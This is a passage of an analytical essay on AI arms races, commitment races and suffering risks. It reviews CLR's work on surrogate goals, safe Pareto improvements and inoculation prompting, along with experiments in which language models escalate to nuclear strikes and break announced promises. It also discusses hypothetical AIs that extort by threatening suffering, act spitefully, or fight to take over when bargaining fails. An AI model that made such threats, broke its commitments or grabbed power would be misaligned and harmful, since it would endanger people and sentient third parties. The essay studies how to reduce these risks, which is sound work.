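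The threatened harm could be suffering if the target cared about people or other sentient beings, as in the extortion that Althaus and Gloor described in 2016. Clifton suspects that cooperation failures involving threats may be particularly harmful when powerful agents represent human values. A spiteful AI might harm others even without a dispute.

It is harder to explain why an AI system would threaten to cause suffering on an astronomical scale, since carrying out the threat would presumably use resources that the system could put toward its own goals. Suppose a threatener gains 5 units of resources when a target gives in and uses 2 units to carry out the threat when the target refuses. It benefits from making threats if targets give in more than about 29% of the time. If carrying out the threat uses 20 units instead, targets must give in more than 80% of the time. Threats on a cosmic scale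 are therefore most worrying if technology makes it possible to create suffering with few resources, or if the threatener badly overestimates how often its targets will give in.

### Would capable agents settle?

A similar calculation for Chicken gives some reason for optimism. If each side loses 100 in a crash instead of 10, each commits with a probability of 0.01 in the equilibrium described above, and they crash in one game out of 10,000. A crash is ten times as bad but happens a hundredth as often, so the average loss from crashes falls. If real AIs behaved like this, the worst threats would do less harm on average than moderate ones.

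DiGiovanni doubts that AIs would reach an equilibrium, because each would have to predict the other's strategy correctly. An AI could study its rival's past behaviour, but most of that behaviour would come from disputes with lower stakes. The AI may also have reasons not to look at its rival's commitments before making its own. If each side wrongly thought the other would almost certainly back down, both might commit to not backing down, however bad the resulting conflict would be.

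Mistakes could also prevent conflict. In the game of Chicken, an AI that overestimates its rival's stubbornness will hold back when it doesn't need to. Torges thinks misperception is much more likely to cause conflict than to prevent it, but nobody has shown this for advanced AI. DiGiovanni's objection is a good reason to distrust the figure of one in 10,000, but it doesn't provide a better estimate.

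The calculation also includes only the two players' losses from a crash. If the victims are digital minds that neither side cares about, their suffering does not make either side more careful. The players might each lose 10 in a crash and crash once in 100 games, whether there are a thousand victims or a trillion. Clifton suggests studying the damage that extortion does to third parties, but does not make this argument.

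Threatening to hurt someone is useless if the target of the threat doesn't care about them, which limits the risk from threats. The worst case is probably a target that cares enough about the victims to be worth threatening but not enough to give in. Victims nobody cares about could still suffer as a side effect of the fighting, but that would be an incidental s-risk.

More intelligent agents might avoid conflict in ways these simple games leave out, such as discussing what a fair division would be or agreeing on a procedure for settling disputes. Torges replies that each procedure would favour one side, so the agents would have to bargain over which procedure to use, and then over how to choose it. He doubts that superintelligent versions of Kennedy and Khrushchev would have been certain to resolve the missile crisis. But he admits that many advanced AIs may be reasonable enough to settle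 on something they can all accept.

The Center on Long-Term Risk also accepts that superintelligent agents will often find ways to cooperate. But it worries that earlier, less capable systems might lock in bad bargaining habits first, or that competition might move too fast for anyone to work out a solution. This is probably the best argument that racing affects the risk of conflict between AI systems, since intelligence helps agents avoid conflict only if they can use it before they commit to a bargaining strategy.

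### Experiments with language models

Several researchers have tested how language models behave in conflicts. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had copies of the same model play a game in which each could attack or do nothing in each round. The game lasted up to ten rounds but ended as soon as either player attacked. The best result for a player was to attack while the other did nothing. The second best was for neither to attack, the third was for both to attack, and the worst was to do nothing while the other attacked.

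Chupilkin ran 320 games with GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini, 80 under each set of conditions:

| Conditions | Games ending in war |
|---|---|
| Two players, unknown length | 65% |
| Three players, unknown length | 81.3% |
| Two players who knew there were exactly ten rounds | 100% |
| Two players who could exchange messages | 42.5% |

The jump with a third player fits the worry that a race with more competitors is more dangerous, and the drop with messages suggests that even unenforceable promises may help. Across all conditions, GPT-5 ended up at war in 96% of its games and Sonnet in 32.5%, and Sonnet never attacked in the basic two-player game. These rates are weak evidence of how often models would crash in Chicken, because attacking rules out the worst result in this game but risks it in Chicken.

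In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, with both sides choosing their moves at the same time. The models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. They never chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time.

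The deadlines in some of Payne's scenarios are the experiment's closest equivalent to the pressure of a race. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Payne notes that the scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways, so time pressure may not explain the whole difference. The scenarios were also deliberately artificial. They had victory conditions and leaders whom Payne had described as risk-tolerant or unpredictable, and these features may have encouraged the models to try to win.

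Models were far less warlike when researchers asked them for advice. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), eight models recommended what a state should do in 76 crises written by experts. They recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of their answers, depending on the model. Gemini recommended actually using them most often, but only 1.9% of the time.

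The benchmark asked single questions, so the model never faced an opponent that escalated over several turns. That may explain much of the difference from Payne's results, and makes it hard to say that language models are aggressive in general. Jensen and colleagues also asked every question five times, and all five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. If a model's choice can change when the question is repeated, a rival AI would have trouble predicting it, which supports DiGiovanni's doubts about equilibrium.

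Current models also do not reliably keep their commitments. In *When Agents Lie* (2026), Llama agents broke their announced commitments about 10% of the time in a game about sharing a common resource, but 99% of the time in a game about whether to visit a potentially crowded bar. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) reports that leading models readily break public promises when doing so benefits them, although the researchers assigned those promises rather than letting the models choose them. This unreliability makes it harder for such models to reach a settlement that others would trust. It also makes their threats less believable, so a commitment race would need AIs that can bind themselves in ways others can verify.

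## How the argument fits CLR's research, and whether slowing the race would help

### Races in the 2020 agenda

Clifton's 2020 agenda treats arms races mainly as one example of a wider problem, in which each side acts sensibly and everyone ends up worse off. Its introduction models them as a Prisoner's Dilemma, with these payoffs for A and then B:

| | B disarms | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| A disarms | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
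| A arms | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

A gains a point by arming, whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both arm and get −2, although both would prefer the −1 they would get if both disarmed. Clifton is describing ordinary arms races between states, but the game also fits AI developers who would all prefer to go slowly but don't want to be the only one doing so.

If that is the right game, goodwill won't end the race, because a developer who trusts its rivals to slow down still does better by speeding up. Developers would need an enforceable agreement. The agenda also includes the Stag Hunt, where each player does best by cooperating if the others cooperate, so players only need confidence in each other. Some recent race models look more like a Stag Hunt, because developers in them act safely if they expect their rivals to.

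Clifton returns to races when discussing the balance of power, asking how one could concentrate or spread AI capabilities without side effects such as fuelling an arms race. Clifton also asks when openness between rivals would restrain commitment races, and how to use that in governing AI. But two AIs could enter a commitment race even if their developers had never rushed to build them.

### What CLR works on now

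By 2024 the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) had an agenda for measuring dangerous traits in language models, and its main worry was suffering that AIs create deliberately during conflict. CLR's *2025 Plans* put most of its research effort into language models, partly to build relationships with AI companies and government safety institutes. Most of its work now falls under two agendas, one on the personalities of language models and the other on safe Pareto improvements (SPIs), changes to how agents bargain that leave every party better off, whatever their original strategies were.

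The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Model Persona Research Agenda* (2026) moves from measuring malicious traits to studying how they arise and how to steer them. It also covers sadism, spite and punitiveness unrelated to conflict. The researchers chose this subject partly because no path to catastrophe stands out as particularly likely, so they want results that would be useful in many scenarios.

One technique they have tested is inoculation prompting. If training data would teach a model a bad trait along with a good one, the trainer adds an instruction asking for the bad trait during training and removes it afterwards. In a toy example on the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page, every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included an instruction to speak Spanish, the model learned to use capitals but still answered in English once the instruction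 was removed. The method also reduced emergent misalignment, the spread of bad behaviour from a narrow training task. Later work found that prompts similar to the training instruction can still bring out the bad trait.

Nearly all of this research tries to make AI systems less dangerous even if developers race to build them, and it does little to slow the race. Caspar Oesterheld's *Self-improvement races* (2017) is about racing, but mainly among AIs that improve themselves recklessly to get ahead of each other. The focus on safer systems makes some sense for a small organisation. DiGiovanni plans to ask AI companies only for precautions that are easy to adopt, and a company in a hurry is more likely to accept those than a pause.

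### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal is one that an agent adopts so that others will threaten that goal instead of what the agent really values. Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work at CLR in 2016, and Baumann named it a year later.

Suppose an AI cares about people, and an enemy might threaten to create suffering minds unless the AI gives it something. Before any threat arrives, the AI's owner also gives it the goal of stopping anyone from building a certain useless sculpture. The AI wants to prevent the sculpture slightly more than the suffering, so threatening to build the sculpture works better for the enemy. If the AI refuses and the enemy carries out that threat, the enemy builds a sculpture instead of creating suffering minds.

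Clifton's threat game shows how both sides can gain. If the target gives in, it loses 5 and the threatener gains 5. If the threatener carries out the threat, the target loses 10 and the threatener loses 2. When the target gives in 30% of the time, the threatener gains an average of 0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 2 = 0.1 from making a threat, and the target loses an average of 8.5. Suppose instead that the sculpture sets the threatener back 1.9 and does no harm to the target's original goals. At the same 30% rate, the threatener gains an average of 0.17, and the target loses only 1.5 by its original goals.

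This works only if the target is as likely to give in over the sculpture as over an equally serious threat to people. If it gives in less often, the enemy will go back to threatening people, and if it gives in more often, others can exploit it. Threats also become slightly more attractive, since with these numbers the threatener breaks even when targets give in 27.5% of the time instead of 28.6%. But that seems a small drawback compared with the suffering avoided when threats target the sculpture instead of people.

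### Renegotiation

Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced the idea of SPIs in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2021). They imagined people who send representatives to play a game for them. They asked whether the people could tell their representatives to ignore some options and value the outcomes differently, so that nobody could end up worse off than if the representatives had simply done their best. Surrogate goals and renegotiation can both achieve this.

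In DiGiovanni's example of renegotiation, two AIs, A and B, bargain over the values of a more powerful successor. A demands a 50% share for its own values. B demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if A refuses. The demands are incompatible, so B sets off the device. With renegotiation, both AIs keep their demands but add a clause to their programs under which, if bargaining fails and the other AI has such a clause too, each will try to take over without using doomsday devices. They still fight, but less destructively. DiGiovanni mentions single combat as a historical precedent.

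Each side makes the same demand as before, so neither has to accept the other's idea of a fair split. This is the main appeal of SPIs, because AIs from different developers may never agree on what is fair.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) examines whether self-interested agents would choose to renegotiate. In its model, each player submits a program that can read the other's code. The players choose their programs simultaneously, using beliefs about each other that may be wrong.

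In one of their examples, two AI assistants arrange a meeting for their owners. The first owner gets a payoff of 3 from an early slot and 1 from a late one, and the second owner's payoffs are the reverse. A third slot gives each owner 1. If the assistants disagree, there is no meeting and both owners get 0. Each assistant might insist on its owner's favourite slot because it expects the other to yield.

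An outcome is efficient if nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse. Here the early and late slots are both efficient, and each owner's less preferred slot is worth 1 to them. Under the theorem's assumptions, each player is at least as happy with a program that guarantees each of them the value of their least favourite efficient outcome if both use such a program. The owners would then get at least 1 each instead of 0.

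Each program lists the fallback outcomes it would accept, and the players take one that appears on both lists, so they don't have to agree on a single fallback in advance. A player can also safely offer a fallback that gives its rival no more than the rival would get by surrendering completely, because the rival then gains nothing by making the talks fail.

The guarantee is modest. In the game of Chicken, with Clifton's payoffs, a player who yields loses 1, and each player loses 10 in a crash. The theorem would cap each player's average loss at 1. The only way to give both players −1 in this game is a lottery in which they crash one time in 10, unless they have a harmless substitute that is worth the same to them. They might agree on something better, but DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that renegotiation doesn't guarantee it. The theorem also covers only the players' own payoffs, so a fallback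 that both can tolerate might still be terrible for victims neither of them cares about.

The assumptions are also demanding. The players must be able to verify how each other's programs would have behaved in other circumstances, and must believe that nobody will punish them for offering to renegotiate. DiGiovanni now says that the theorem's algorithm needs reworking because it offers the fallback unconditionally, so a rival risks little by renegotiating more aggressively. Making the offer conditional looks like an easy fix, but he has not yet confirmed that it works.

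Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, study SPIs that rely on promises whose breach others can detect from the players' actions. One such promise is to disarm, meaning not to take certain actions. Disarmament is closer to what states already do in arms control than reading each other's source code is.

### Why AIs might not use these remedies

Even if an SPI would leave everyone better off, an AI might expect to do better by refusing it. A 2026 post summarised on the Center on Long-Term Risk's research page names three obstacles:

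- **Higher demands.** A fallback makes failure less costly, so each side may demand more, much as insurance can make people careless.
- **Signalling aggressiveness.** An AI might refuse to take part in order to look tough.
- **Choosing between SPIs.** The parties may want different SPIs, which brings back the bargaining problem they were trying to escape.

An AI could deal with the first obstacle by accepting a fallback only if its rival demands no more than it would have if the AI had refused. But a rival that expects most AIs to accept a fallback might demand 60% from all of them, when it would have demanded 50% from one it knew would refuse. This meets the condition, because the rival demands the same from AIs that accept and AIs that refuse. It also makes conflict with those that refuse more likely.

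DiGiovanni expects that advanced AIs will probably use SPIs anyway, but he worries that early decisions could rule them out. For example, a developer might forbid its AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then killed everyone, nobody could approve a surrogate goal. An exception for that case would solve the problem with almost no downside, but the developer would have to think of it in advance.

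Timing may also matter, because surrogate goals arguably work only if an AI adopts them before it makes any other bargaining commitments. Otherwise, whoever sets the AI's demands knows that a failed negotiation will lead only to something harmless, such as the building of a sculpture, and so has less reason to keep the demands reasonable.

A race could plausibly make both mistakes more likely, but this is an inference, because the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) does not say so. Its summary of the agenda refers to the risk that early AI development "forecloses the option" of SPIs. DiGiovanni blames hasty commitments, ignorance and commitment races between AIs, and he doesn't mention competition between developers as a cause. The inference is reasonable, but the developer in his example went wrong by being cautious about misalignment, and a slower developer could make the same mistake.

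### Agreements between developers and between states

Torges considers what developers could do if they understood the danger of conflict between their AIs. They could keep their projects separate but make the systems compatible, for instance by agreeing on how to train them for negotiations. Or they could build one joint system, so there would be no second AI to bargain with.

He prefers the joint system, especially in a close race. It would remove both the race between the partners and the bargaining between their AIs, and would make it harder for either partner to back out. But the partners would have to agree on what the system should value, and pooling their resources might speed up AI development.

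Compatible systems would be easier to arrange than a merger of two organisations, which takes far more administration. Once two developers had agreed on a standard, neither would gain by abandoning it, so the agreement would need little enforcement. Torges knows of no case where rivals merged their projects to solve a coordination problem. The partners behind CERN, Concorde and the International Space Station mostly wanted to share costs or expertise.

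Even a sensible safety rule could make racing worse. If every new AI had to show that it could bargain peacefully with existing ones, later developers would have to adapt to whoever released theirs first. Torges notes that developers might then race to set those terms.

He also thinks that today's developers may find agreement easier than their AIs would, because they don't yet know which arrangement will favour them. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) makes a similar point about society as a whole. Some deals benefit everyone only while nobody knows how the future will turn out, so waiting to learn more could make them impossible. Slowing the race would give people more time to negotiate, but also more time to discover what they stand to lose from a deal.

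By December 2026, governments had issued declarations and called for a global framework, but no binding international limit on building superintelligent AI was in force. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would halt dangerous advances while letting people keep using safe, existing AI.

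### Would less racing mean less suffering?

A race might end with one winner, who would have no rivals left to threaten. Clifton adds that this holds only once the winner is dominant, and that scholars of international relations disagree about which distributions of power are safest. The period just before victory could be especially dangerous, since a state that expects to lose its independence may prefer to fight while it still can.

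The winner might also be cruel, and nobody could stop a sadistic ruler or a spiteful AI that controlled everything. Having several powers raises the risk of extortion and war, but a decent one might restrain the others. It is hard to say whether one power or several would be more dangerous without knowing who would win.

A slowdown could leave more rivals in the race by giving stragglers time to catch up. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, disaster is more likely when the race is close, so a leader that paused alone and lost its margin could raise the risk. A joint pause that preserved the leader's margin would not have this effect.

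Winning the race might not bring domination. A 2019 post listed by the Center on Long-Term Risk gives a common argument for this. Technology seldom advances in sudden jumps, rivals buy or steal what they lack, and weaker powers form coalitions against the strongest. If that is right, racing wouldn't end conflict, because the winner would still have to bargain with powerful rivals. States would also have less reason to race, provided they believed the argument. A state that wrongly expected its rival to dominate might still race, or start a war to prevent that domination.

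Whether one power can conquer the rest depends partly on whether attack is easier than defence. If defence is easier, several powers can survive, and Baumann's worry about actors whom nobody can deter becomes plausible. Even if the race slowed, a well-defended power that tortured digital minds at home could still use them to extort concessions from a more compassionate one, since it would not need to cross a border to carry out the threat.

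CLR's research could also do harm, because techniques that make peace agreements credible can make threats credible too. Human law limits this problem by enforcing only some commitments. Clifton points out that someone who makes a threat usually can't ask the authorities to lock him up if he fails to carry it out. There might be no such limit on the commitments AIs can make.

DiGiovanni acknowledges that trying to protect SPIs could have large and harmful side effects. He therefore concentrates on clear mistakes in models' reasoning instead of trying to change their overall approach to bargaining. He also plans to keep a benchmark for SPI research inside CLR for now, since AI companies could use it to train models that are better at abstract reasoning in general. These precautions seem sensible, but they don't help much if the basic techniques for credible commitment spread anyway.

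Slowing the race could have so many opposing effects that it may be impossible to give a meaningful probability that it would reduce s-risks. In 2025 the Center on Long-Term Risk started a "strategic readiness" agenda to study when and how interventions robustly reduce these risks. In *Bracketing Cluelessness* (2025), a paper the Center lists, Kollin, Clifton, DiGiovanni and Macé argue that people who judge actions by all their consequences should often consider themselves clueless about which action is best. One response they develop is to set aside the beneficiaries for whom we have no idea what would be best and decide by the effects on everyone else.

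A drawback of this approach is that its rankings can be circular, with A above B, B above C and C above A. The paper's conclusion is also awkward for an organisation devoted to s-risks, since it favours helping people in the near term over trying to shape the distant future. By the same reasoning, someone could support slowing an arms race because it would make people alive today safer, even with no idea how the slowdown would affect the risk of astronomical suffering.
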